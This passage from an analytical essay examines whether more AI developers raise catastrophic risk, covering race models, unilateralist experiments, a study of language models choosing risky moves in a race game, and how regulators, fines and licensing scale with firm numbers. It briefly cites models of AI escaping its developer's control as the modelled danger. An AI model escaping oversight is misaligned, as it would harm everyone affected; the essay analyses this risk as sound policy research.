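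This is a real improvement, but much of the problem remains. One person deciding alone would wrongly act only 25 percent of the time, and a majority vote among the fifteen would do so less than 2 percent of the time. Caution can reduce the error rate further. If a wrongful release is a little over twice as bad as a missed opportunity, the post's formula gives a long-run wrongful release rate of about 12 percent, but the group then misses about 69 percent of good releases. Part of the problem is that a signal in this model is only good or bad. People who can tell a strong signal from a weak one can do better, as the 0.83 threshold shows.

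Bostrom and colleagues had anticipated the objection and used this kind of reasoning to derive their own thresholds. They doubted that people would manage it, because the calculation is hard, real values rarely reduce to a single number, and each person would have to estimate how many others could act and what those others know. In response, the post cites a study of federal auctions in which firms bid rationally, and jury experiments in which individuals partly followed the strategic logic.

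*It Only Takes One* (Lewis, Allen and colleagues, 2024) reports eight experiments with 1,518 participants, including AI researchers, doctors and elected policymakers. People often acted when their own information only slightly favoured it, even though others might have known more. Reluctance to be solely responsible for a bad outcome made people less willing to act. This effect was usually the weaker of the two, but it reduced excessive action when only a few people could act and they knew the stakes were high.

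In one of the experiments, each member of a group received a private hint about which of two boxes held a prize and was told how reliable the hint was. The group opened the first box unless at least one member insisted on the second. *Unilateralist*, Baldava's computer re-creation of this game, approximates the results. In groups of three, participants required about 76 percent confidence before insisting, which is close to the best strategy. In groups of ten, they required about the same confidence, although the best strategy requires about 90 percent. Individuals also varied widely, so even a group with the right average could contain someone too willing to act.

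### Companies with private test results

The auction evidence is a poor guide to AI companies. A firm that bids too much loses its own money, so it has a strong reason to learn caution. A developer that releases a harmful model bears only part of the damage and keeps the revenue. Policy analyst Dean Ball, quoted in Willison (2026), explains that developers recover much of a model's cost in the few months after release, so each week of delay is expensive. A release can therefore be profitable even when a rival has already released something similar, contrary to the rational argument's assumption that a developer gains nothing by acting second.

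Private test results weaken the argument further, because even a developer that wanted to learn from its rivals' restraint would often learn little. A rival's silence may mean that its tests found a danger, that its model isn't finished, or that it is using the model internally without telling anyone. Exchanging test results before release would help more than asking each company to imagine what the others had found.

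Outsiders also struggle to tell why one company acts after another has refused. Axios' *Safety guardrails loosen as AI rivalries grows* (2026) reports that OpenAI announced a deal to supply models for classified government networks hours after Anthropic refused on safety grounds, though OpenAI said it shared many of Anthropic's concerns. OpenAI may have sincerely judged the risks to be smaller, as in the model, or it may have wanted the contract.

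Lewis and colleagues' finding about small groups is more hopeful, since there are few frontier developers and their leaders know the stakes are high. But participants in those experiments held back because they feared being solely responsible. A company that expects a rival to release a similar model within months can tell itself that the outcome would have been the same if it had held back.

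## Does adding rivals make each developer less careful?

The calculations so far have kept each developer's chance of a dangerous deployment fixed as the number of developers changed, but adding rivals may change that chance. A developer that expects to lose customers and investors by finishing second has a reason to skip tests it would otherwise run. Several researchers have modeled this pressure as a race, and they reach different conclusions about what happens when one more rival joins.

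The total risk doesn't depend only on how careful each developer is. Adding a rival can make every developer slightly more careful and still raise the total risk, because one more developer could fail. It can also lower the total risk while making every developer less careful, if only the winner's care matters and the winner tends to be a careful one.

### A race with one winner

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models n teams competing to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a capability c, a random number between 0 and μ, and chooses a safety level s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is c − s, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI succeeds with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s. The losing teams' carelessness does no harm in this model, because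 only the first AI matters.

The number μ measures how much capability matters compared with cutting corners. Dropping every precaution adds 1 to a team's score. If μ is 1, this brings the weakest possible team level with the strongest possible team at full safety. If μ is 6, it closes only a sixth of the gap between them. Enmity, e, measures how much a team minds a rival winning. A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 − e. At e = 0 it does not care who wins, and at e = 1 it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

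If no team knows any team's capability, even its own, all n teams choose the same safety level s, and each wins with probability 1/n. Armstrong and colleagues thought in 2013 that AI researchers were close to this position, since they knew their resources but not how hard the problem was.

If one team cuts its safety by a small amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/μ, however many teams there are. Winning is worth s to it and losing is worth s(1 − e), a difference of se, so the cut gains it εse/μ. The cut also makes a disaster more likely if the team wins, which happens one time in n, so the cost is ε/n. No team wants to change its choice once the gain equals the cost, which happens at s = μ/(en). The risk is therefore

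P(disaster) = 1 − μ/(en)

or zero if μ is at least en. With e and μ both equal to 1, the risk is 50 percent for two teams, 67 percent for three and 80 percent for five. More teams raise the risk because each one wins less often, so the danger of its own AI weighs less in its decision, while the reward for cutting corners stays the same.

The result can reverse if each team knows its own capability but not the others'. A strong team takes more precautions because it expects to win even with them, while a weak team takes fewer to improve its chances. A team with capability x chooses safety x/(en − e + 1), or full safety if that figure exceeds 1. Adding teams lowers the figure, so every team becomes less careful unless its figure stays at 1 or above. But a larger group is more likely to contain a strong team, and in this version the strongest team always wins.

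The table gives the chance of disaster when enmity is 0.5, calculated from the formulas of Armstrong and colleagues.

| What each team knows | μ = 2, two teams | μ = 2, five teams | μ = 6, two teams | μ = 6, five teams |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No team's capability | 0% | 20% | 0% | 0% |
| Its own capability | 19% | 44% | 2.1% | 0.5% |
| Every team's capability | 23% | 45% | 8% | 19% |

When teams know only their own capability, five teams are more dangerous than two if μ is below about 3.8, and safer if it is above. This reversal disappears when teams know everyone's capability, because the leader takes precautions in proportion to its lead over the second team, and that lead tends to be smaller in a larger group.

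Today's developers are probably closer to the bottom row of the table than to the middle one, because they can test one another's released models, though not unreleased ones. The reversal also depends heavily on the assumption that the race ends with the first success, so that the losers do no harm. If every team at μ = 6 went on to deploy its AI at the safety level it had chosen knowing only its own capability, the chance of at least one disaster would be about 23 percent with two teams and 76 percent with five. These figures are only a rough guide, because teams that expected every AI to be deployed would choose different safety levels.

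### Dividing the same resources among more firms

In that model, a new team brings its own capability and takes nothing from the others, but real developers compete for many of the same chips and researchers. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) instead examines what happens when more firms share a fixed pool of resources. The firms are racing to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that performs a wide range of cognitive tasks at or above human level. Each firm divides its resources between speed, which improves its chance of finishing first, and safety, which slows the firm down but makes its AGI less likely to cause a catastrophe.

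Splitting the pool among more firms shifts resources from safety to speed. AGI arrives sooner and is more likely to be catastrophic. Here, extra rivals make each firm less careful and also raise the total risk.

The model also has a critical market size, the number of firms below which a firm can expect to benefit from building AGI, even allowing for the danger. When there are more firms than this, building AGI has a negative expected value, but firms still race. Dziuda explains in an article by UChicago Harris (2026), the public policy school where two of the economists work, that a catastrophe harms a firm whether or not it raced, so it may as well try to win.

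Suppose a catastrophe would harm a firm as much as winning would benefit it, and call that amount 1. Suppose also that AGI has a 60 percent chance of causing a catastrophe. A firm that builds it can expect to lose 0.2 (a 40 percent chance of gaining 1 and a 60 percent chance of losing 1). If a rival builds equally dangerous AGI instead, the firm can expect to lose 0.6, because it faces the same danger with no chance of the gain. Every firm would therefore prefer that nobody built AGI, but each would rather build it than let a rival do so.

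*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) reaches a similar result with a model from finance that treats development as an option to invest. In what it calls the "suicide region", competition forces firms to invest and deploy as fast as they can, even though they expect to lose money. This contradicts the idea behind nuclear deterrence that the prospect of a large enough shared catastrophe makes everyone hold back.

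In the model of Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues, giving each firm more resources always makes AGI arrive sooner, but the effect on safety depends on the number of firms. When there are few firms, the extra resources can make AGI safer, because firms spend some of them on safety. Past the critical number of firms, the extra resources make AGI more dangerous.

How well this model fits depends on where a newcomer's resources come from. A company that hires its rivals' engineers and outbids those rivals for scarce chips splits existing resources among more developers, whereas a government or rich investor that pays for new data centres adds to the total.

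### Sharing the danger but not the prize

Gan gives each company the same computing power however many rivals it has, so adding rivals doesn't divide resources. Each company chooses what share to use for making its models more capable. Five percent goes to safety research, and the rest serves customers. Faster research brings the most advanced systems sooner but leaves less time to learn how to make them safe. A catastrophe at any company destroys the value of all of them. If there is none, one company wins a commercial prize, and a company that reaches the most advanced systems earlier is more likely to win it.

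A company deciding whether to slow down by a month has to weigh the reduced danger against later profits and a greater chance that a rival wins the prize. In Gan's main version, the industry's hazard at a given pace doesn't depend on the number of companies, and each of the N companies contributes 1/N of it. A company that slows down alone therefore removes only 1/N of the hazard that the whole industry would remove by slowing down together, but it bears the full loss from its own delay.

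Let V be the amount by which a month's delay across the industry would lower the total hazard. A company accepts the delay only if

V ≥ Nr + κ(N − 1)π

Here r is the monthly cost of waiting for profits, κ measures how much a head start improves a company's odds, and π is the prize's share of the industry's final value. If a common rule slowed every company equally, nobody would lose ground to a rival, and the industry would accept the delay whenever V was at least r. With Gan's figures, r is 0.25 percent a month. Companies racing one another accept the delay only when V is at least 5.0 percent with two companies, 8.3 percent with three and 10.6 percent with four, so they go faster as their number grows.

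| | Computing power spent on capability | Months to the most advanced AI | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Common rule for every company | 0.06% | 69 | 6% |
| Two companies racing | 11% | 28 | 53% |
| Three companies racing | 50% | 18 | 75% |
| Four or five companies racing | 95% | 15 | 81% |

These figures illustrate a mechanism and do not estimate the real danger. The 75 percent risk for three companies is an assumption, and Gan chose κ so that three companies would use half their computing power for capability. Only the changes from that starting point are results of the model. Even these are limited, because four companies already use all the computing power not reserved for safety on capability, so adding a fifth cannot increase their share. If Gan starts from 25 percent for three companies instead, a common rule lowers the risk to about 4 percent, so the gap between racing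 and coordination shrinks from 69 percentage points to 21.

Most of the pressure in the main scenario comes from the prize. If the prize went to a random company regardless of speed, three companies would use only 0.33 percent of their computing power for capability, and the chance of catastrophe would be 12 percent. Competition also reduces the benefit of better safety research. If safety research became a quarter more productive and companies kept the same pace, the risk would fall from 75 to 63 percent. But companies would respond by raising the share they use for capability from 50 to 61 percent, so the risk would fall only to 66 percent.

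In Gan's alternative version, where each company adds a fixed amount of hazard, an extra rival no longer reduces a company's responsibility for the danger. The prize still tempts each company to hurry, but that temptation is strongest with three companies and weakens after that. By Gan's formula, each company is exactly as careful with four rivals as with one. But five companies create two and a half times as much hazard as two, so the total risk keeps rising even when extra rivals don't make each company less careful.

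One company can reduce the risk only a little by slowing down alone. If one of the three adopts the pace of the common rule, its rivals cut their capability spending only from 50 to 35 percent. The risk falls to 57 percent, about a quarter of the reduction the rule would achieve if it bound all three. The White House accord of September 2026 has even less effect on the pace in Gan's model, because it sets no limit on speed.

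Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues find that rivals should slow down if one company convincingly commits to doing so. In Gan's model, the response depends on the number of companies, N. If one company slows down slightly, the others do the same only when the prize is worth more than N(N − 2) times what each company would be worth without it. That condition always holds for two companies. With three, the prize must be worth more than three times that amount, and with four, more than eight times. Below those levels, the others speed up if they can.

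Gan also finds that the race would disappear if every company immediately published all its findings about capability. Nobody could get ahead, so speed would not help win the prize. Each company's research would also move every company forward, so each would have to weigh all the danger its research created. The industry would slow to the pace of the common rule. Gan acknowledges that real publication is late and incomplete, and that foreign rivals can read it too. A larger gap is that Gan's model covers only the danger from AI that escapes its developer's control. It leaves out people who use published AI models or methods to build weapons, so the result doesn't support releasing the weights of an AI model that could help them.

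### When the least restrained developer sets the risk

Polborn finds that the danger is greatest with two rivals and that further rivals reduce it. In the model, each of N developers chooses x, how much freedom to give its technology. If the highest x crosses an unknown threshold, there is a catastrophe and each developer loses 1. Otherwise, one developer wins a prize worth π. Each developer's chance of winning is its x^α divided by the sum of x^α for all developers. The exponent α measures how decisive a lead is. If α is close to zero, the winner is chosen almost at random, and if α is very large, the developer with the highest x nearly always wins.

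A developer whose x is below the highest gives up some of its chance of winning without making anyone safer, so it loosens its restraints until it catches up. All developers therefore end up at the same level, which depends on the developer that values winning most, since that developer is the most tempted to go further. Many levels can be stable, including no restraint at all. Polborn relies on Hirshleifer's argument that people in weakest-link problems tend to settle on the safest stable level.

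The cost of going further barely depends on the number of rivals, because "dead is dead, no matter how many other players die". The benefit shrinks, however. A slight advantage over a single rival is much more likely to decide the contest than the same advantage over nine. When all developers are level, the benefit of moving slightly ahead is proportional to (N − 1)/N², which is 0.25 for two developers, 0.16 for five and 0.09 for ten. In an example where the risk rises in proportion to x, the chance of catastrophe at the safest stable level is

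P(catastrophe) = 1 / (1 + [N²/(N − 1)] × [(1 + π/N)/(απ)])

Suppose the benefit of winning is only a tenth as large as the harm from a catastrophe, so that π is 0.1. When α is 3, the chance of catastrophe is 6.7 percent with two developers, 4.5 percent with five and 2.6 percent with ten. When α is 30, the chances are 42, 32 and 21 percent respectively. A developer with no rivals would take no risk, because it would win anyway.

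The finding that two is the worst number of developers holds only if π is no more than 1, meaning that a developer values winning no more than avoiding the catastrophe. A developer with π equal to 1 would accept an even chance of winning the prize or causing the catastrophe, and Polborn thinks almost anyone would refuse such a bet. That is convincing if the catastrophe is human extinction, but less so if it kills a million strangers and leaves the company solvent. If a developer values winning twice as much as avoiding the catastrophe, the same formula gives three as the worst number, and if ten times as much, four.

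Adding a developer lowers the risk only if the newcomer is also no keener to win than the existing developers. For two developers with π at 0.1 and α at 3, adding a third like them lowers the risk from 6.7 to 6.1 percent. If the third values winning twice as much as they do, the risk rises to 11 percent, because the other two relax their restraints to keep up with it.

### Why the models disagree

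The two models differ most importantly in how much danger a developer adds by going faster. In Polborn's model, a developer that moves ahead of the others raises the risk for everyone, itself included, by the full amount. In the main version of Gan's model, it adds only 1/N of the risk that all N developers would add by speeding up together, so developers in a larger group have less reason to hold back. In Gan's alternative version, each developer's contribution stays fixed, and the temptation to hurry declines once there are more than three developers, much as it does in Polborn's model once there are more than two.

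In Polborn's model, total risk falls as developers are added only because they all share one unknown threshold. If each developer instead ran a separate risk of the same size, with α at 3 and π at 0.1, the total would be about 13 percent for two developers, 21 percent for five and 23 percent for ten. Each of the ten would be running less than half the risk of each of the two, but that greater caution would not offset the extra chances of failure. This calculation leaves out how developers would change their behaviour if their risks were separate.

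The answer depends on whether the developers all share a danger or each adds a separate one, and both kinds probably exist. A new developer could make its rivals slightly more careful about a shared danger while adding a risk they can do nothing about, such as the theft of its weights.

Developers have another reason to neglect safety when they must share a fixed pool of resources, which Polborn leaves out. In that model, loosening restraints uses no resources, and a newcomer takes nothing from the others. If the newcomer competed for the same chips and staff, the firms could become less careful even though a small lead over many rivals was worth little.

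The models also differ on whether knowing about rivals is dangerous. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, teams are safest when they don't know how close their rivals are, because a team that knows has more reason to cut corners. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Gan, 2026) finds that hidden capabilities make it harder for two firms to keep slowing down together. The two results are compatible. A company that learns its rival is close may hurry if it is deciding on its own, but it needs much the same information to check whether the rival is keeping to an agreement.

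The decisiveness of a lead can matter as much as the number of developers. In Gan's model, halving the effect of a head start on a company's odds would cut the risk with three companies from 75 to 49 percent, a slightly larger reduction than if one of the three dropped out. Doubling the effect would make three companies race as hard as four or five. In Polborn's example, ten developers in a decisive contest run three times the risk of two developers in a less decisive one. A market in which customers can easily switch to a later, safer model may therefore be less dangerous than one with fewer companies and a permanent winner.

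### Waiting for someone else to go first

A rival can also give a developer a reason to wait, because whoever deploys first tests the technology for everyone. *AI Safety and Competition* (Choi, Jeon and Menicucci, 2026) models two firms that can each deploy now or later. Either firm's technology may be unsafe, and the two technologies tend to be safe or unsafe together. A firm that deploys early gets a larger share of the market, and its experience reveals whether its technology is safe. A firm that waits can run private tests, which are less conclusive, and watch what happens to its rival.

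Competition can lead the two firms to deploy too early or to hold back too much, compared with what would maximize their combined earnings. When the technology is fairly unlikely to be unsafe, both may deploy too early. When it is more likely to be unsafe, each may wait in the hope that the other will go first, although they would earn more in total if both deployed. When the risk is higher still, neither deploys early, which is also best for them jointly. In some cases, each firm rushes only because it expects the other to.

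Developers are more likely to rush to deploy when their technologies are similar. A head start is worth most when the rival's product also turns out to be safe, since a rival with an unsafe product would have to leave the market anyway. When the technologies are more alike, a firm with a safe product is more likely to face a rival whose product is also safe. In the earlier calculations, correlated failures lowered the total risk if each developer's own risk stayed the same. Choi and colleagues give a reason why it might not: the similarity that makes developers fail together also encourages them to deploy too soon.

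In this model, a firm that discovers its product is unsafe can withdraw it and prevent further harm. A developer cannot withdraw published weights or an AI that has escaped its control, so waiting for a rival's results helps only if everyone survives them. The model also covers only two firms, so it doesn't show whether a third would make the others more willing to wait or more afraid of being left behind.

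### Experiments with people and language models

All these models assume that developers work out their best response to one another. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026) tested how people behave in a simple race. The 340 volunteers who completed the game were recruited online and played in pairs. In each round, each player chose Safe, which moved them forward one step, or Unsafe, which moved them 1.5 steps and paid more. The game lasted at least five rounds and then had a 20 percent chance of ending after each one. The player ahead at the end won 100 units, or the two shared the prize if they were level.

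The winner could then suffer a setback that wiped out all their earnings. The chance of a setback was the share of rounds in which they had chosen Unsafe, multiplied by a maximum of 10, 60 or 90 percent that the researchers set for each pair. A player who lost the race faced no setback.

Players had a strong incentive to choose Unsafe. In a race of nine rounds, the expected length, two players who always chose Safe would earn 59 units each. If both always chose Unsafe, with the maximum chance of a setback at 90 percent, each could expect about 7. But a player who chose Unsafe once, against a rival who never did, would win the whole prize with a 10 percent chance of a setback, and could expect about 99.

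Fernández Domingos and Han found no significant difference in how safely people played when the maximum was 90 percent and when it was 60 percent, although they had predicted safer play at 90 percent. People's general willingness to take risks, measured beforehand, did not predict their choices either. Players chose Unsafe more often when the maximum was 10 percent, a condition the researchers added after seeing the early results.

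The clearest pattern was that players copied each other. The odds that a player chose Unsafe were more than twice as high if a rival had chosen Unsafe in the previous round than if the rival had chosen Safe. The evidence for the effect in the paper's title is weaker. In the most detailed analysis, players who were behind took more risks if both players had just chosen Safe, but this effect was barely statistically significant, and it was not significant when the researchers left out each player's first choice. They had not planned either analysis in advance.

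Every race had two players, so the experiment could not test the effect of adding rivals. If developers copy each other's risk-taking, adding rivals might make each one less careful, because a larger group is more likely to include someone who takes the first risk. But a setback in this game harmed only the player who had taken the risks, whereas in most of the models above a catastrophe harms careful developers too. That shared harm might make people more cautious, or it might make caution seem pointless if they expect a rival to be careless.

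In *Humans Are More Diverse*, Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues (2026) did vary the number of players, but with language models in place of people. The models played the same game, extended to races of up to five companies. In 180 exploratory races with three to five players, all using OpenAI models, risky choices neither rose nor fell steadily as the group grew, and the pattern depended on the model.

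Differences between models were much clearer. In the first five rounds of two-player races, GPT-5-nano chose Unsafe 17 percent of the time, compared with 33 percent for Claude Opus 5, 83 percent for Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite and 56 percent for the human volunteers.

In the larger races, GPT-5-nano took more risks when it was last (33 percent of choices) than when it was leading or level with the leader (20 percent). When the researchers told it to play an executive with a high appetite for risk, it took more risks in the lead (63 percent) than in last place (50 percent). GPT-5.4-nano chose Unsafe about 85 percent of the time whatever its position.

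These choices probably do not reflect strategy. Pham and colleagues tested how well a smaller model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, understood the game. It gave the right answer 97 percent of the time when recalling the rules, but only 22 percent of the time when updating the state of the race and 17 percent when calculating expected payoffs. Changing the game's story but not its rules raised the model's rate of Unsafe choices from zero to as much as a third. The researchers did not run this full check on the OpenAI models that played the larger races.

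The payoffs also change as players join. When everyone chooses Safe, each company earns 1 unit per round in a two-player race, earns nothing in a four-player race, and loses 0.2 units in a five-player race. So even if risky choices had risen steadily with the number of players, it would have been unclear how much of the rise was due to pressure from extra rivals and how much to the lower income from playing safe.

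## How complete must a regulator's coverage be as the number of firms grows?

A regulator could catch faults that hurried or over-optimistic developers miss, but it can check only a limited number of developers each year. A simple model shows what happens when the number of firms exceeds that limit. The model and its figures are invented for illustration.

Let N be the number of firms and R the number of thorough checks the regulator can make in a year. Each firm has a serious fault with probability v, independently of the others. A check finds the fault with probability d, the detection rate, and the firm then fixes it before it does any harm. The regulator checks each firm at most once a year and chooses at random if it can't check them all. Coverage, c, is therefore R/N, or 1 if the regulator has capacity to spare. At each firm, a fault escapes with probability v(1 − cd), so

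P(nothing escapes) = (1 − v(1 − cd))^N

Assuming every escaped fault leads to a dangerous deployment, this is the earlier formula for separate chances of failure, with v(1 − cd) in place of p.

The table uses a v of 5 percent, a detection rate of 90 percent and ten checks a year. Each of the last two columns changes only one of these figures.

| Firms | Coverage | Nothing escapes | If checks never missed a fault | If the regulator could make 20 checks |
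|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 100% | 97.5% | 100% | 97.5% |
| 10 | 100% | 95% | 100% | 95% |
| 20 | 50% | 57% | 60% | 90% |
| 40 | 25% | 21% | 22% | 33% |

The chance that no firm deploys a dangerous system falls slowly up to ten firms and steeply after that, because the regulator can check only ten. Each of the first ten adds a 0.5 percent risk, the chance that it has a fault and the check misses it. An eleventh firm adds the full 5 percent risk of a fault, because the regulator must leave either it or another firm unchecked. The change is sharper when checks are better. An unchecked firm is about ten times as dangerous as a checked one here, but would be only twice as dangerous if checks found half of all faults.

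To keep a 90 percent chance that no one deploys a dangerous system, the regulator needs coverage of about 65 percent with five firms, 88 percent with ten and 99 percent with twenty. With more than 21 firms, even full coverage is not enough, because the checks miss too many faults. With forty firms, the regulator would need full coverage and a detection rate of about 95 percent.

### Unchecked firms and missed faults

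With ten firms, every fault that escapes was missed by a check. With forty, an average of 1.5 escaped faults a year are in firms that the regulator never checked, and only 0.05 are in firms that it did check. A regulator with more firms than it can check should therefore hire more inspectors, while one that already checks every firm needs better tests, fuller access or more time per check. A second check also helps, but only if it uses different methods, because repeating the same test may miss the same fault.

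Coverage and detection enter the formula only as a product, so a regulator can trade one for the other. Suppose a regulator checks ten of twenty firms with a detection rate of 90 percent. It then halves the length of each check so that it can cover all twenty, and its detection rate falls to 60 percent. The chance that no firm deploys a dangerous system rises from 57 to 67 percent. The shorter checks would lower that chance only if the detection rate fell below 45 percent.

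Detection may be the harder problem with AI. *From Principles to Rules* (2024), a paper on how specific AI regulation should be, explains that testers have to draw out a model's hidden capabilities, for instance by giving it tools or training it further, and that the best techniques differ between models. A developer's own staff know which techniques work on their model, so government testers are likely to miss capabilities that the company could have found.

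### What penalties can add

The model holds v fixed, but firms that expect punishment take more care, even if the regulator never visits them. The economist Gary Becker started thinking about deterrence in the 1960s, when he was late for a student's oral examination and needed to park. He recalled in *The Economic Way of Looking at Life* (1992) that parking illegally made financial sense because the likely cost of a ticket was less than the price of a car park.

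*Crime and Punishment* (Becker 1974, first published in 1968) treats offenders in general as making this calculation. If they care only about the average outcome, a government can halve the chance of conviction, double the penalty and have the same number of offences, while spending less on police and courts. The cheapest policy is then a tiny chance of an enormous penalty. Becker did not think this described real offenders well. Studies of serious crime in the United States suggested that likely conviction usually deterred people more than severe punishment, in which case some real level of enforcement is worth paying for.

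Suppose a firm would save $10 million by skipping a precaution. If the regulator can check every firm, it finds the resulting fault 90 percent of the time, and a fine of just over $11 million makes skipping unprofitable. With forty firms and ten checks, it finds the fault 22.5 percent of the time, and the fine has to exceed $44 million. If fines of that size cut v from 5 to 1 percent, the chance that nothing escapes among the forty firms would rise from 21 to 73 percent. Doubling the number of checks instead would raise it only to 33 percent. Fines do less to prevent honest misjudgements, although they may persuade a firm to test more thoroughly.

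The argument fails when the harm exceeds what the firm can pay. Shavell (1986), in *The Judgment Proof Problem*, points out that someone with $30,000 will treat a liability of $100,000 the same as one of $30,000. An electricity company with assets of $100 million may build a nuclear plant that could cause billions of dollars of damage, because it cannot lose more than $100 million. A developer whose AI could cause a global catastrophe would be in the same position, and a further penalty would have no effect if the catastrophe also destroyed the company or the courts.

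Punishing the dangerous act instead of the harm solves part of this problem. *Economic Analysis of the General Structure of the Law* (Shavell 2003) gives an example of an act that brings someone a benefit of 50 and has a 10 percent chance of causing harm of 1,000. The threat of paying for the harm deters only people with at least 500 to lose, while a certain penalty for the act itself deters anyone with at least 50. If the state caught only 22.5 percent of such acts, as in the case of forty firms, the penalty would deter anyone with at least about 222 to lose, still less than half the amount needed when people are punished only for harm. A government could apply this to AI by fining developers heavily for skipping a required test, whether or not anything went wrong.

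Governments could also require firms to buy insurance. Shavell's 1986 article shows that firms that cannot pay for the harm they might cause have little reason to buy it voluntarily, because part of the premium would cover losses they would never have borne. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* therefore proposes a legal requirement, designed so that a single specialised insurer covers a few major AI developers for catastrophic risks. That insurer would have its own reasons to inspect them. But its funds would be limited too, so it could not pay for the very largest catastrophes either.

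### Choosing firms, and finding them

Real regulators can target their inspections instead of choosing firms at random. The US Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) is responsible for about 8 million workplaces and, even with help from state agencies, can visit less than 1 percent of them, according to Conversable Economist's *Improving Regulatory Targeting* (2024). In *Improving Regulatory Effectiveness through Better Targeting* (2023), Johnson, Levine and Toffel studied a programme in which OSHA chose some workplaces at random. Each inspection prevented an average of 2.4 serious injuries over the next five years, a reduction of 9 percent. They estimated that OSHA could have prevented up to twice as many injuries by using machine learning to pick the workplaces where an inspection would help most.

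Targeting helps in the model as well. Suppose that ten of the forty firms each have a 14 percent chance of a serious fault and the other thirty each have a 2 percent chance, which keeps the average at 5 percent. Checking ten firms at random gives a 20 percent chance that no serious fault escapes, while checking the ten riskiest raises it to 47 percent. The thirty safer firms together still have a 45 percent chance of producing at least one fault. The regulator must also know which firms are risky. OSHA can learn that from a long record of injuries, but an AI regulator trying to prevent a first catastrophe has no such record.

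A regulator can't check firms it doesn't know about, and those firms have little reason to fear a fine. If the regulator checks all ten firms it knows of, one unknown firm lowers the chance that no one deploys a dangerous system from 95 to 90 percent. Finding and checking that firm would raise the chance nearly as much as making the other ten checks perfect.

Belfield suggests that regulators look for the computing power. Companies would report large data centres and planned training runs, and auditors could send cryptographic puzzles to randomly chosen chips. A chip that failed to solve its puzzle in time might be in use for a secret training run. This approach works best if capability depends on the size of the initial training run (pretraining). Caputo (2025) argues that this dependence is weakening and that regulators will struggle to keep track of developers as more appear in more countries.

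A regulator may know about some firms but have no authority over them. Kumar and Manning (2025), in *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, note that neither European nor American rules would apply to a model trained and offered only in another jurisdiction, such as China. A catastrophe caused by such a model could still cross borders. A careful foreign developer that its own government checks well adds little to the risk facing a regulator in Brussels or Washington, but a developer that nobody checks adds its full risk.

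### Approval before sale

A regulator that inspects only a sample of products lets the rest go ahead uninspected. Under *approval before sale*, nobody may sell or use a product until the regulator has reviewed it, so a shortage of inspectors delays products instead of letting them through unchecked. With forty firms and ten reviews a year, only ten firms can deploy each year. The chance that no dangerous system is deployed that year stays at 95 percent, but the last firms in the queue wait more than three years.

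Firms waiting for approval will press for faster reviews. If the regulator cut each review to a quarter of its length to clear the queue, and its detection rate fell to 50 percent, the chance that no dangerous system gets through would be 36 percent, not much better than the 21 percent from thorough checks on a random sample. Requiring approval therefore protects people only if the regulator can resist this pressure.

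Shavell compares prevention with punishment in everyday settings. A city may refuse to let a restaurant open until it passes a safety inspection, but putting a police officer in every car to prevent bad driving would be far too expensive. Prevention is most attractive when violators are hard to catch or have too little money for fines to deter them. It is less attractive when the state knows much less than the firm about how dangerous an act is, because officials may block harmless acts.

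AI developers fit both descriptions. They know more about their models than any government does, which counts against approval, but no fine could match the harm from a catastrophe, which favors it. The second point seems stronger if the harm could be irreversible, for the same reason that a veto over releases can be justified.

*Certified Safe* (2024) quotes Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, and Jason Matheny, the head of the research organisation RAND, supporting licensing in Senate testimony. It also describes a proposal by Senators Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley to make licences conditional on testing before deployment.

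Belfield describes how approval could be required before a large training run, as with rocket launches and some high-risk biological experiments, or before release. A review only before release would come too late for dangers that arise while a company uses a model internally.

### A tolerable rate of harm, or no failures at all

Becker asks "how many offenses should be permitted" because preventing every offense would cost too much. This is the right question for most regulators. A workplace regulator cannot prevent all injuries, so it does well if it prevents many of them at a reasonable cost. But a regulator that must prevent even a single catastrophe can do equally good work and still fail if one occurs.

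In the forty-firm example, the firms would average two serious faults a year without a regulator. Ten checks prevent an average of 0.45 of these, or 22.5 percent. For ordinary accidents, that reduction is worthwhile because each prevented fault spares somebody harm. But the chance that at least one fault gets past the regulator falls only from 87 to 79 percent, so the checks achieve very little if one fault is enough for a catastrophe.

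The value of an additional check also depends on the kind of harm. For ordinary accidents, each check prevents 0.045 faults on average, however many other firms the regulator checks. If the regulator starts with the riskiest firms, later checks prevent less, and it eventually makes sense to stop. When a single dangerous system could cause a catastrophe, each check is worth more if the other firms are already covered. Among forty equally risky firms, the first check raises the chance that no firm deploys a dangerous system by 0.6 percentage points, and the fortieth raises it by 3.7. A government that pays for half the coverage it needs therefore gets much less than half the benefit.

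No regulator can guarantee that it will catch every dangerous system, so a government has to decide how much risk it will accept, and over how long. If each year has a 95 percent chance of being safe, the chance of ten safe years in a row is only about 60 percent. The regulator also gets little feedback. A workplace regulator can use injury figures to check each year whether it is improving, but a regulator of catastrophes may see no failures at all before the first catastrophe.

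### Can close oversight survive more developers?

Several proposals would have officials examine each AI developer closely and use their own judgement instead of applying fixed rules. *Regulatory Supervision of Frontier AI Developers* argues that governments should give officials this much discretion only where nothing else works, and that frontier AI is such a case.

A regulator can organise such oversight around the *safety case*, a structured argument by the developer that its system is safe enough. Safety cases cost more to enforce than fixed rules, because each one needs review by people able to judge unfamiliar arguments, whereas it is usually clear whether a firm has followed a rule. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) lists a small number of covered developers among the conditions that favour the approach, because enforcement then costs less and reviews are likely to be quicker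 and more thorough. The condition held in 2024, when only a handful of companies were developing frontier AI, but according to the paper it is unclear whether it will last.

If each of the five to ten companies carries out one or two frontier training runs a year, as Belfield expected, a regulator would need to do five to twenty reviews a year. A regulator with capacity for ten might not manage them all. The burden grows if companies update their models every few months and each update needs a new review.

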